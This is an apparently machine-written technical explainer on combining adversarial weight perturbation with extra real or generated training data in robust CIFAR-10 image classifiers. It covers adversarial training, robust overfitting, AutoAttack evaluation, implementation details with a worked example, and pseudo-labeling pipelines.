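# Adversarial weight perturbation combined with extra and generated training data in robust image classifiers

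## Adversarial training, robust overfitting and two ways to reduce it

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) helps train image classifiers to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to their input. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) proposed it in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* as an addition to adversarial training, the standard method for building such classifiers. Adversarial training trains the network on images that an attack has altered to raise its error. AWP clearly helps when the network trains only on the original labeled images. Most of the strongest robust classifiers also train on extra images, either real photographs from other sources or samples from a generative model, and the benefit of AWP is harder to judge in that setting.

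### What an attacker may do

A network can classify photographs almost perfectly and still fail on altered copies that look the same to a person. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, includes as a baseline an ordinary classifier that gets 94.78% of unaltered test images right and 0.0% under attack. This baseline is a WRN-28-10, a wide residual network with a depth of 28 and a width multiplier of 10. The larger WRN-34-10 and WRN-70-16 appear throughout this literature.

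Most experiments on AWP use images from CIFAR-10 and the same threat model, which specifies what the attacker may do. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 color photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, frog and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The attacker may change an image $x$ into any $x'$ with $\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where $\epsilon = 8/255$. The L-infinity norm of a difference is its largest absolute entry, so the attacker may change every color value of every pixel at once, but each by at most 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, about 3% of the range.

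In *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) also give the attacker full knowledge of the model, including its weights. They use limits on image perturbations that were standard in the literature and small enough that the true label should not change. They acknowledge that withstanding such perturbations is necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

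### The training problem

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{w}\; \rho(w), \qquad \rho(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\ell\big(f_w(x_i'),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $f_w$ is the classifier with weights $w$, $y_i$ is the correct label of image $x_i$, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the classifier gives the correct class a low probability. The inner maximum is the loss on the worst allowed alteration of each image. The outer minimum is over the weights, and $\rho(w)$ is the adversarial loss.

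Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from a random point inside the allowed range and repeats one step:

$$x' \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x' + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'}\,\ell(f_w(x'),y)\big)\Big)$$

For each color value, the gradient gives the direction that raises the loss. The step moves every value by the same amount $\alpha$ in that direction, and the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ pulls any value that has passed the limit back to it. A common setting on CIFAR-10, called PGD-10, is ten steps of 2/255, which is enough to move a value from one edge of the allowed range to the other.

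The network then takes an ordinary training step on the altered images, even though the worst alteration itself depends on the weights. Madry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, which shows that for continuously differentiable functions, the gradient at the inner maximizer is a descent direction for the whole problem. The theorem motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works, because PGD finds only an approximate maximizer and many networks contain units with kinks. In their experiments, the adversarial loss did fall consistently. Training with PGD-10 takes much more computation than ordinary training, because each step needs ten gradient calculations for the attack before the one that updates the weights.

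A popular variant is TRADES. Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors of a classifier under attack into two parts. Natural error covers images it gets wrong anyway. Boundary error covers images it gets right but which lie so close to the decision boundary that an allowed alteration pushes them across. The TRADES loss has a term for each:

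$$\rho^{\mathrm{TRADES}}(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big\{\mathrm{CE}\big(f_w(x_i),y_i\big)+\beta\cdot\max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_w(x_i)\,\|\,f_w(x_i')\big)\Big\}$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss on the unaltered image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predicted probabilities move when the attacker alters the image. The weight $\beta$ balances the two terms, and a larger $\beta$ favors robustness over accuracy on unaltered images. The label $y_i$ appears only in the CE term, so the KL term can be computed for unlabeled images, which makes it easier to add images in bulk.

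### How researchers score a robust model

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly no matter how an attacker alters the images within the limit.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for very small networks. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a stronger attack might cause more errors, and a weak attack can make a poor model look good.

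Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of PGD's failures as an attack to its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. When a classifier is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero in floating-point arithmetic, so PGD has no direction in which to change the image. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing any of its predictions. In one published CIFAR-10 model, they found that the gradients were zero almost everywhere and that dividing the scores by a constant made PGD work again.

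Their answer was AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune:

1. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. It begins with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, restarting from the best point so far.
2. Auto-PGD on a different loss, which divides the gap between two class scores by another difference of scores, so that rescaling the outputs has no effect.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the prediction.
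4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the model, up to 5,000 times per image.

Each attack runs only on the images that the classifier still gets right after the earlier attacks. Croce and Hein tried the sequence on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It gave lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and the gap was more than ten percentage points for 13 models. They present it as a minimum test for new defenses and don't claim it is definitive.

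The choice of attack can reverse a comparison. Wu and colleagues report results for TRADES and for MART, another adversarial training loss, which puts extra weight on images that the model gets wrong. With a WRN-34-10, MART is more accurate than TRADES under 20-step PGD (58.56% against 56.33%) but less accurate under AutoAttack (51.10% against 53.08%). Claims about AWP often concern differences of two or three points, so a gain measured only with PGD is fairly weak evidence. Robust accuracy below means accuracy under AutoAttack unless the text names another attack.

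Robust models also lose clean accuracy, and papers seldom report how much. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the 98 CIFAR-10 models that RobustBench lists for this threat model with ordinary classifiers. The robust models average 53.44% robust accuracy and 87.49% clean accuracy, which is 7.6 points below the clean accuracy of ordinary networks with the same or a closely related architecture. For the 41 models with an exact architectural match, the difference is 7.9 points, so the approximate matches don't seem to change the average much.

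### Robust overfitting

The test accuracy of ordinary image classifiers usually keeps improving, or at least holds steady, after they have fitted the training images almost perfectly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that when networks are trained adversarially, their robust accuracy on test images starts to fall at some point while their robust accuracy on training images continues to rise. They named this robust overfitting.

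Wu and colleagues saw clear robust overfitting when they adversarially trained a PreAct ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10. They trained it for 200 epochs (passes through the training set) and cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on the test images, measured with the PGD-10 attack, peaked at epoch 103 and had fallen to 43% by epoch 200. Over roughly the same period, robust accuracy on the training images rose from about 60% to about 84%. The final gap between training and test images was 41 points, compared with less than 10 in ordinary training.

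Rice and colleagues found the same pattern on four datasets and under two kinds of limit. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust accuracy against PGD fell from a peak of 56.8% to 48.6% at the end of training. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5% at the smaller limit of 4/255. The pattern also occurs with TRADES.

The simplest defense against robust overfitting is early stopping, which means keeping the model saved when robust accuracy peaked. In experiments by Rice and colleagues, plain PGD training with early stopping reached 56.8% robust accuracy, against the 56.6% reported in the TRADES paper, so the apparent advantage of TRADES disappeared on this measure. Papers since then tend to report both the best checkpoint (the saved model with the highest robust accuracy during training) and the last checkpoint (the model at the end). A method that only prevents the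 late decline shows a large gain at the last checkpoint and none at the best one. Rice and colleagues chose the best checkpoint by its test-set score for these comparisons, which inflates the result somewhat. Holding out some training images for the choice avoids this.

The cause of robust overfitting is still an open question. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, suggest that early in training a network relies on features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. In their account, the network later drops these features because they raise the score of the wrong class and so keep the training loss up, even though they help on new images. This remains a hypothesis, supported by a correlation across checkpoints and a proof for a synthetic data model. Their experiments also show that robust overfitting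 is much milder at a perturbation limit of 2/255 than at 8/255.

### Perturbing the weights, or adding images

Rice and colleagues tried the usual methods for reducing overfitting: penalties on large weights, blanking out patches of the images (cutout) and blending pairs of images (mixup). None did better than early stopping alone, but AWP and added data both do.

AWP makes the adversarial loss less sensitive to changes in the weights. Wu and colleagues had moved the weights of trained networks in random directions and found that the gap between training and test robustness was small where the adversarial loss rose slowly (a "flat" loss landscape) and large where it rose steeply. So they trained for flatness directly, by nudging the weights at each step to where the adversarial loss is higher and taking the gradient there. They regard this as complementary to perturbing the images, because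 an altered image is a worst case for that image alone, while a change in the weights affects every image at once. With the ResNet-18 and 20-step PGD, AWP raised robust accuracy at the last checkpoint from 44.44% to 54.73%. At the best checkpoint, in a run with a smaller weight perturbation, it rose from 52.79% to 55.39%. The AWP gain (robust accuracy with AWP minus robust accuracy without it, all else equal) is thus about ten points at the last checkpoint and under three at the best. Flatness isn't sufficient by itself. The early-stopped network had the flattest landscape of the methods they compared but not the highest test robustness, because it had stopped before it was robust enough even on its training images.

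Training on extra images can also reduce robust overfitting. The images don't need human labels, since an ordinary classifier can supply them. Of the remedies Rice and colleagues tried, only this kind of training produced some checkpoints that beat early stopping, though test performance varied wildly from epoch to epoch. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with and without 500,000 additional images from a collection of 80 million small pictures. The additional images completely eliminated robust overfitting, whereas without them robust accuracy dropped soon after the learning rate was cut.

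Many recipes also include weight averaging (WA), which keeps a running average of the weights, $\theta' \leftarrow \tau\theta' + (1-\tau)\theta$ with $\tau$ close to 1, and classifies test images with $\theta'$ instead of the final weights $\theta$. Rebuffi and colleagues found that models trained with WA still overfit without added data, and that WA still helps when data is added.

### RobustBench and its "Extra data" column

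Researchers usually compare robust training methods on RobustBench. Its maintainers run AutoAttack on each submitted model and publish its clean and robust accuracy. If another attack has reduced robust accuracy further, they also publish that lower figure. To keep the scores comparable, they exclude classifiers that have zero gradients, make random predictions or solve an optimization problem for each image, because standard attacks tend to fail on these for reasons other than real robustness. Bunzel found that the newest of the 98 CIFAR-10 entries for this threat model date from 2024.

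The table has an "Extra data" column because, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues explain, such data gives a clear advantage in both clean and robust accuracy. A check mark means the model trained on real images from outside the original training set. A model that trained on a million generated images gets a cross, and a note under its title gives the number. This is presumably because a generative model that saw only CIFAR-10 brings in no outside photographs. Filtering the table for models without extra data therefore still leaves many that trained on far more than 50,000 images, and readers have to check the notes to find out which.

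Wu and colleagues have two entries in the table, both trained with AWP. A WRN-28-10 trained with external data reaches 60.04% robust accuracy, and a WRN-34-10 trained without added data reaches 56.17%. Because the architectures differ as well as the data, the gap between these entries does not isolate the effect of either AWP or the external data. The table also lists a model without AWP for each architecture. The WRN-28-10 counterpart is the 2019 model of Carmon and colleagues, whose recipe for training on unlabeled images Wu and colleagues extended. The WRN-34-10 counterpart is the original TRADES model, which uses a slightly smaller perturbation limit of about 7.9/255. Different teams trained the two models in each pair, so other training details may also differ, and the gap within a pair is only a rough guide to what AWP contributed.

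AWP's contribution is harder to predict with added data than without. Wu and colleagues found that, even without AWP, a network trained on extra unlabeled images had a flatter loss landscape and a smaller gap between training and test robustness than one trained with plain adversarial training. If added data and AWP address the same weakness, AWP may add less to a network that already has the data.

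## How to run the weight-perturbation step

AWP takes the gradient for each update at weights that the trainer has first nudged uphill. To derive this step, Wu and colleagues start from the adversarial loss $\rho(w)$ and add the amount by which it rises when the weights move by a small $v$. The two copies of $\rho(w)$ cancel:

$$\min_w\;\Big\{\rho(w)+\big[\rho(w+v)-\rho(w)\big]\Big\}=\min_w\;\rho(w+v)$$

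Adversarial weight perturbation penalizes a steep loss landscape by training the model at perturbed weights $w+v$. The perturbation $v$ increases the loss as much as possible within the limit $\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|w_l\|$ for each layer $l$. Gamma, usually 0.005 or 0.01, is the maximum size of the perturbation as a fraction of the layer's weight norm.

### One TRADES-AWP update

Write $L(w)$ for the TRADES loss on one batch, with the altered images held fixed. One update then goes as follows.

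1. Craft the altered images $x'$ at the current weights $w$, with ten PGD steps that raise the KL penalty. The random start is essential here, because the penalty has zero gradient at the unaltered image.
2. Calculate the gradient $g=\nabla_w L(w)$ of the whole TRADES loss and turn it into a perturbation, layer by layer:
$$v_l=\gamma\,\|w_l\|\,\frac{g_l}{\|g_l\|}$$
3. Move to $w+v$ and calculate a new gradient there on the same altered images, $h=\nabla L(w+v)$.
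4. Put the weights back to $w$.
5. Apply the update $w\leftarrow w-\eta h$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

In pseudocode, with a running average of the weights at the end:

```
for each batch (x, y):
    x_adv = attack(w, x)                  # 10 PGD steps on the KL term

    g = gradient of L at w                # uses x, x_adv, y
    for each layer l:
        v[l] = gamma * norm(w[l]) * g[l] / norm(g[l])

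    saved = copy of w
    w = w + v
    clear stored gradients
    h = gradient of L at w                # same x, x_adv, y

    w = saved
    w = w - lr * h                        # ordinary optimizer step
    w_avg = tau * w_avg + (1 - tau) * w
```

Wu and colleagues order the last steps differently, as $w\leftarrow(w+v)-\eta h-v$. The result is the same except for the effect of weight decay, the small pull of the weights toward zero that most recipes include, because the optimizer then applies it to $w+v$ instead of $w$. With their weight decay of 0.0005, a learning rate of 0.1 and gamma at 0.005, the two orders differ by at most 0.000025% of the layer's norm per step.

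The altered images in step 3 are slightly out of date because the attack ran against $w$, not $w+v$. Generating them again against $w+v$ would nearly double the computation needed for training.

### A worked example

Take a network with a single layer of two weights, $w=(3,4)$, and let the loss on the current batch be

$$L(w)=0.8\,w_1^2+0.45\,w_2^2,\qquad \nabla L(w)=(1.6\,w_1,\;0.9\,w_2)$$

The norm of the weights is 5, so with gamma at 0.01 the perturbation has length 0.05. The gradient at $(3,4)$ is $(4.8,3.6)$. Its length is 6, so its direction is $(0.8,0.6)$ and the perturbation is

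$$v=0.05\times(0.8,\;0.6)=(0.04,\;0.03)$$

At the perturbed weights $(3.04,4.03)$ the loss is 14.70, up from 14.40, and the gradient is $(4.864,3.627)$. The trainer restores $(3,4)$ and applies this gradient with a learning rate of 0.1:

$$(3,\;4)-0.1\times(4.864,\;3.627)=(2.5136,\;3.6373)$$

Without AWP, the same step would have ended at $(2.52,3.64)$. AWP pushed the first weight down by a further 0.0064 and the second by a further 0.0027. Most of the extra push is along the first weight, where the loss curves more sharply (1.6 against 0.9). For any smooth loss and a small weight perturbation $v$, $\nabla L(w+v)\approx\nabla L(w)+Hv$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. AWP thus adds approximately $Hv$ to the ordinary gradient, which drives the weights away from sharply curved regions.

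### Why an uphill direction, and why a relative size

A trainer could also move the weights in a random direction, which needs no extra gradient. Wu and colleagues tried this with a PreAct ResNet-18. Random perturbation hardly changed test robustness for gamma up to 0.3 and lowered it from 0.6 upward. It needed a gamma of 1, which makes the noise as large as the weights, to produce a loss landscape as flat as AWP did at 0.005.

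A PAC-Bayes bound (a type of guarantee on how far test error can exceed training error) gives a theoretical argument for AWP. Under this bound, the expected adversarial error is at most the sum of the adversarial training error, the average rise in loss under random weight noise, and a complexity term assumed to be constant. The worst-case rise is at least as large as the average rise, so reducing the worst-case rise helps keep the bound low. The evidence that AWP beats random noise is experimental, because the bound doesn't explain why AWP would do better than a method that targets the average rise directly.

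The limit is relative to the size of each layer's weights because weights in one layer can be many times larger than in another. In a network with ReLU units (which pass positive values unchanged and set negative ones to zero), multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged. An absolute limit of 0.05 would be 1% of the norm of a layer with norm 5, but only 0.1% after that layer's weights were multiplied by 10. Wu and colleagues measured size with both the L1 and the L2 norm and found almost no difference in test robustness.

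### Choosing gamma

Wu and colleagues swept gamma on a PreAct ResNet-18 for plain adversarial training and for TRADES. Robustness improved notably with both methods for gamma between 0.001 and 0.005, though the best value differed between them. In the comparison with random noise, the useful range for plain adversarial training extended to 0.01. At 0.02 the loss landscape was flattest and the gap between training and test robustness smallest, but robust accuracy fell on both training and test images. The perturbation barely flattens the landscape if it is too small and makes the network hard to train if it is too large.

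Later work has mostly kept these settings. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) and *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) both use 0.005, citing earlier papers. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) uses a different value for each loss, and so do the example commands in the code for *Geometry-aware Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, a later variant of AWP.

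| Work | Training loss | Limit on images | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, ResNet-18 | cross-entropy | L-infinity and L2 | 0.01 |
| Wu and colleagues, wide networks | cross-entropy, TRADES, MART, RST | L-infinity | 0.005 |
| *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* | cross-entropy | L-infinity | 0.01 |
| *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* | TRADES | L-infinity | 0.005 |
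| *Geometry-aware Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* | cross-entropy | L-infinity | 0.0125 |
| *Geometry-aware Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* | MART | L2 | 0.01 |
| *Geometry-aware Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* | TRADES | L2 | 0.005 |

For TRADES, the settled choice of gamma is 0.005. Cross-entropy training seems to tolerate about twice that. Robust self-training (RST) is the only row that involves unlabeled images. It trains adversarially on the original data plus images that a standard classifier has labeled. Wu and colleagues gave it the same 0.005 as the other wide networks, but they swept gamma only in runs on the original data. The best gamma could well be different with added images, so a sweep for those runs should include values below 0.005.

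Gamma also interacts with the learning rate. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) describes a stress test in which a WRN-34-10 continued training with only one attack step per image. Such training tends to collapse into gradient masking, where the model's gradients no longer guide attacks to damaging changes, so the model looks robust but isn't. A larger gamma delayed the collapse at a fixed learning rate, and lowering the learning rate made training more stable when gamma was fixed at 0.01. The resulting recipe keeps gamma constant while the learning rate falls along a cosine curve. One-step attacks are an extreme case, but a gamma copied from a paper with a different learning-rate schedule may still need a new sweep.

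### One ascent step is enough

The published algorithm has three settings that control how hard it searches: the number of attack steps on the images, ascent steps on the weights, and alternations between the two. The defaults are 10, 1 and 1. If there are several ascent steps, each gets an equal share of gamma, so the total length of the weight perturbation stays within the limit.

Wu and colleagues got almost the same test robustness with 1, 5 and 10 ascent steps. Alternating two or three times between perturbing images and weights brought small improvements but took much more computation. The two-weight layer suggests why extra steps add little. Its gradient pointed along $(0.800,0.600)$ at the original weights and along $(0.802,0.598)$ after the first ascent step, so a second step would have gone in almost the same direction. The loss surface is close to a plane over so short a distance,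 at least in a smooth example like this one.

### Warm-up

The published pseudocode applies AWP from the first step, but the released code for TRADES-AWP first trains for 10 epochs without it, as a warm-up. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss* reports that cross-entropy training reached higher robust accuracy with this setup than with the released cross-entropy setup. But the TRADES code, unlike the cross-entropy code, also skips standardizing the images (subtracting the mean color and dividing by the standard deviation), so the comparison doesn't show how much warm-up contributes. Warm-up settings also vary in the example commands for the geometry-aware variant, which use 5 for cross-entropy and MART and 0 for TRADES.

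A plausible reason to delay AWP is that robust overfitting, the problem it addresses, hasn't begun early in training. The network still fits even the training images poorly at that point. A run with added images should define the warm-up in training steps, since an "epoch" may then cover a different number of images. Ten epochs over the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images at a batch size of 128 come to about 3,900 steps, or 5% of a 200-epoch run.

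### What it costs

Wu and colleagues report that AWP makes training about 8% longer. This is consistent with the added computation, since plain PGD-10 training needs eleven forward and backward passes over each batch, ten of them for the attack, and AWP adds one more, an increase of about 9%.

AWP should add proportionally more computation with TRADES, because every gradient of the loss on the weights needs both the unaltered and the altered images. The count is then 12 units without AWP and 14 with it, about 17% more. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* reports timings consistent with this count. On a ResNet-18, an epoch took 182 seconds with plain PGD-10 training and 228 seconds with TRADES-AWP, an increase of 25%, compared with 27% by the count. This comparison doesn't isolate the time AWP adds, because the loss also changes. TRADES-AWP with only two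 attack steps took 95 seconds, 42% of the ten-step time, compared with 43% by the count.

The percentage of extra computation that AWP adds depends on the attack. With two attack steps, AWP would increase the computation for TRADES by about half. Adding training images doesn't change the percentage as long as the attack and batch size stay the same.

### When a batch mixes original and added images

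Because one $v$ serves the whole batch, original and added images both help to choose its direction. Wu and colleagues describe RST-AWP in words rather than in pseudocode of its own: the update runs exactly as in TRADES-AWP, on the original and the newly labeled images together. Their general formula for training with unlabeled images also has a weight $\lambda$ on the added part:

$$L(w)=L_{\text{orig}}(w)+\lambda\,L_{\text{added}}(w)$$

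Because the ascent step uses the gradient of this combined loss, the perturbation becomes

$$v_l=\gamma\,\|w_l\|\,\frac{g_l^{\text{orig}}+\lambda\,g_l^{\text{added}}}{\big\|g_l^{\text{orig}}+\lambda\,g_l^{\text{added}}\big\|}$$

The loss weight $\lambda$ changes the direction of $v_l$ but not its length, which is always $\gamma\|w_l\|$. Suppose that in the layer $(3,4)$, again with $\gamma=0.01$, the original images have the gradient $(1,0)$ and the added images $(0,1)$. Without the added images, $v$ is $(0.05,0)$, and the loss on the original images rises by about 0.05. With $\lambda=1$, $v$ is $(0.035,0.035)$, and the loss on the original images rises by about 0.035. With $\lambda=2$, $v$ is $(0.022,0.045)$, and the rise is about 0.022. Real gradients from the two groups will rarely be perpendicular, and when they point in similar directions, the added images change $v$ little.

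The share of added images in the batch also acts as a loss weight. If the code averages the loss over all images in a batch and 70% of them are added, the combined gradient points the same way as if the code averaged the two groups separately and multiplied the added-image average by $\lambda=0.7/0.3\approx2.3$. Changing the mix or the loss weight therefore changes the weight perturbation as well as the update. Tuning either one without AWP doesn't account for its effect on the perturbation.

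The ascent step can also calculate $v$ from only part of the batch. DAJAT, the main method in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, trains on several versions of every image: one with a simple crop and flip, and others with strong changes such as shears and color shifts. To save computation, it calculates $v$ from the simple versions alone and uses it for the loss on all of them. With a WRN-34-10, DAJAT reached 56.96% robust accuracy, against 55.87% for TRADES-AWP with weight averaging. The two methods differ in several ways, so this is evidence that a perturbation from part of the batch can work, but not that it is better than one from the whole batch. DAJAT's extra images are also altered copies of the originals. For a batch with added images, the analogous choice is to calculate $v$ from the original images only, which would keep the pressure toward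 flatness on them but make the ascent gradient noisier.

Large runs usually split each batch across several GPUs. To apply the same perturbation on every GPU, the code has to average the ascent gradient across GPUs before it computes $v$. Otherwise each GPU perturbs its copy of the weights in a direction that depends on the images it received.

### Updating the running average

Weight averaging should use the restored weights. If the code updates the average while the network is still at $w+v$, the result is the correct average plus an average of recent perturbations. These perturbations don't cancel out, because each one points toward higher loss from the weights at its own step. When these directions are similar across successive batches, the average is off by nearly the full length of $v$. With a decay of 0.995, the value used in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification*, the average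 reflects roughly the last 200 steps.

If the weight average is updated too early, the averaged model does worse than it should while the unaveraged model scores normally. This is easily mistaken for an incompatibility between weight averaging and AWP. The correct order, as in the pseudocode, is to update the average after the optimizer step.

### Common faults

When gamma is too large, the model fails to reach high robust accuracy even on its training images, which is called robust underfitting. Robust accuracy also falls on the test images, and the gap between the two becomes small. Neither a small gap nor a loss of clean accuracy is a warning sign by itself, since a well-tuned AWP run can have both. In the ResNet-18 runs of Wu and colleagues with gamma at 0.01, clean accuracy at the best checkpoint fell from 85.57% to 82.00% while robust accuracy rose. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial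 Training* (2022) describes a general conflict in which worst-case weight perturbation narrows the gap but also undermines the improvement in robustness. It proposes limiting the perturbation with a rule called the loss stationary condition. A simpler check is to halve gamma and see whether robust accuracy rises on both training and test images.

If the code never removes the perturbation, every step leaves the weights shifted slightly further in a direction that raises the loss. The ordinary update can hide this at first. In the worked example, a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the first weight by 0.486, far more than the leftover 0.04 raises it. After two tenfold cuts in the learning rate, the update is only about 0.005, so each step raises the weight by 0.035. The loss starts to climb after a learning-rate cut, which is also when robust overfitting usually begins. The two can be told apart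 by training accuracy, which rises with robust overfitting and falls with a leftover perturbation. A direct test is to set the learning rate and weight decay to zero and run one full update, which should leave every weight unchanged. Restoring a saved copy of the weights passes this test exactly, while subtracting $v$ can leave rounding errors, particularly with 16-bit weights.

Failing to clear the gradients is a related mistake. Common training frameworks add each new gradient to the stored one until the code clears it. If the ascent gradient is still stored, the update uses $g+h$, which in the example is $(9.664,7.227)$ instead of $(4.864,3.627)$. The run then behaves as if the learning rate were about twice as high.

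Batch normalization causes the least visible problem. It rescales a layer's inputs with the mean and variance of the current batch during training, but uses running values collected during training at test time. AWP adds forward passes at $w+v$, and if these update the running values, the restored network is tested with statistics from slightly different weights. Clean and robust accuracy then look worse in evaluation mode than in training mode. If accuracy recovers after the restored network collects fresh statistics from some training images, the running values were the cause. Freezing them during passes at the perturbed weights and collecting them at $w$ fixes the problem. A weight-averaged model needs its own statistics for the same reason.

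It is unclear how much this hurts in practice. At a gamma of 0.005 the perturbed weights are very close to the originals, but small differences in these statistics can matter. DAJAT keeps separate statistics for its simple and strongly altered images, and *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* reports notable gains from this even where the two sets of statistics were nearly identical.

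## How added data changes the problem that weight perturbation addresses

Wu and colleagues designed AWP to narrow the gap between training and test robustness, but with enough added data, robust overfitting disappears without AWP. How much AWP still helps depends on how much of its original gain came from preventing the decline in robust accuracy late in training, and on what limits the network's robustness once that decline is gone.

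### Why the extra images need no labels

Adversarial training seems to need far more images than ordinary training. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, studied a toy problem where this is provable. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and an "image" is a random point from a normal distribution centered at $y\mu$ in $d$ dimensions. The classifier predicts the sign of $\theta\cdot x$, where $\theta$ is the average of the training points after each has been multiplied by its label:

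$$\theta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i x_i$$

If $n_0$ labeled points are enough to classify about two thirds of unaltered points correctly, high robust accuracy takes on the order of $n_0\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ points, which is far more when $d$ is large. With fewer than roughly a $1/\log d$ fraction of that number, no learning method can achieve robust accuracy much better than chance.

Carmon and colleagues proved that the extra points can be unlabeled. Their procedure calculates $\theta$ from the $n_0$ labeled points, uses it to guess labels for the rest, and then averages again with the guessed labels. Wrong guesses cancel part of $\mu$ in the average, but with high probability at least a sixth of it remains. The noise shrinks toward zero as points accumulate, so the direction of the new $\theta$ approaches that of $\mu$. Their proof requires 72 times as many points as with true labels,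 a factor that doesn't grow with the dimension. If only half of the unlabeled points belong to the problem and the rest are irrelevant, the procedure needs twice as many relevant points, and so four times as many in total.

Experiments on photographs are consistent with the result for a linear classifier on normal distributions, though the two settings are very different. SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, has 73,000 core training images and 531,000 easier extra ones. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, Carmon and colleagues got 75.3% robust accuracy against PGD from the core set alone, 86.0% after adding the extra images with guessed labels, and 86.4% after adding them with true labels. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar result for CIFAR-10, where unlabeled images gave over 95% of the benefit of the same number of labeled ones.

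### Robust self-training on external images

RST applies the same idea to neural networks:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labeled images, with no attack.
2. Use it to label the unlabeled images. These guesses are called pseudo-labels.
3. Train a new network adversarially on both sets with the TRADES loss, with a weight on the unlabeled part.

The first classifier only has to be accurate, which is easy on CIFAR-10. The number of images matters for the second classifier because it has to be robust.

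Carmon and colleagues took their unlabeled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10. Most images in that collection show things outside the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so the team trained a classifier with eleven outputs, one for each class and one for "none of these". After excluding any image close to one in the CIFAR-10 test set, they kept the 50,000 images per class with suitable scores, or 500,000 in total.

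With these images, a WRN-28-10 reached 62.5% robust accuracy under a PGD attack tuned against it, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES model. Clean accuracy also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%. Self-training on the same images without attacks during training gave 96.4% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, so the images improve robustness only when the loss includes a robustness term.

A fifth of the images (100,000) gave roughly half of the performance gain, though Carmon and colleagues warn that tuning problems make their trend in the amount of data hard to interpret. The selection doesn't have to be perfect, since there was still a noticeable gain when half of the unlabeled images were random ones from the collection.

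### Training on generated images

The maintainers of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew it because it contained offensive images. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, looked for a replacement that needs nothing beyond the original training set. They train a generative model and an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, sample new images from the generative model, and label the samples with the classifier. A robust network then trains on a mixture:

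$$L(w)=\alpha\,L_{\text{orig}}(w)+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{gen}}(w)$$

In practice $\alpha$ is the share of original images in each batch.

Even very poor generated samples help a little. Gowal and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the pixels of each class and drew blurry images from it. With 80% original images in each batch, these raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 by 0.93 points. Samples from a denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), which generates an image by removing noise in many small steps, raised it by 6.29 points. Gowal and colleagues suggest that useful samples must come from roughly the same distribution as the training images without duplicating them. Mixup fails the second condition, because in the feature space they used, the nearest neighbor of a mixup image was a training image 90% of the time. The nearest neighbor of a DDPM sample was a training image,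 a test image or another sample with more nearly equal frequency.

Errors in the pseudo-labels did surprisingly little harm. The WRN-28-10 reached 58.15% when the labeling classifier was only 74.47% accurate and 60.73% when it was 95.68% accurate, compared with 54.44% with no generated images.

In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) kept most of this pipeline but replaced the generator with EDM, a newer diffusion model. Their EDM generates images for a requested class, which serves as the label. To get 1 million images, they generated 5 million, scored them with a standard classifier and kept the top 20% in each class. For larger sets, they skipped the filtering.

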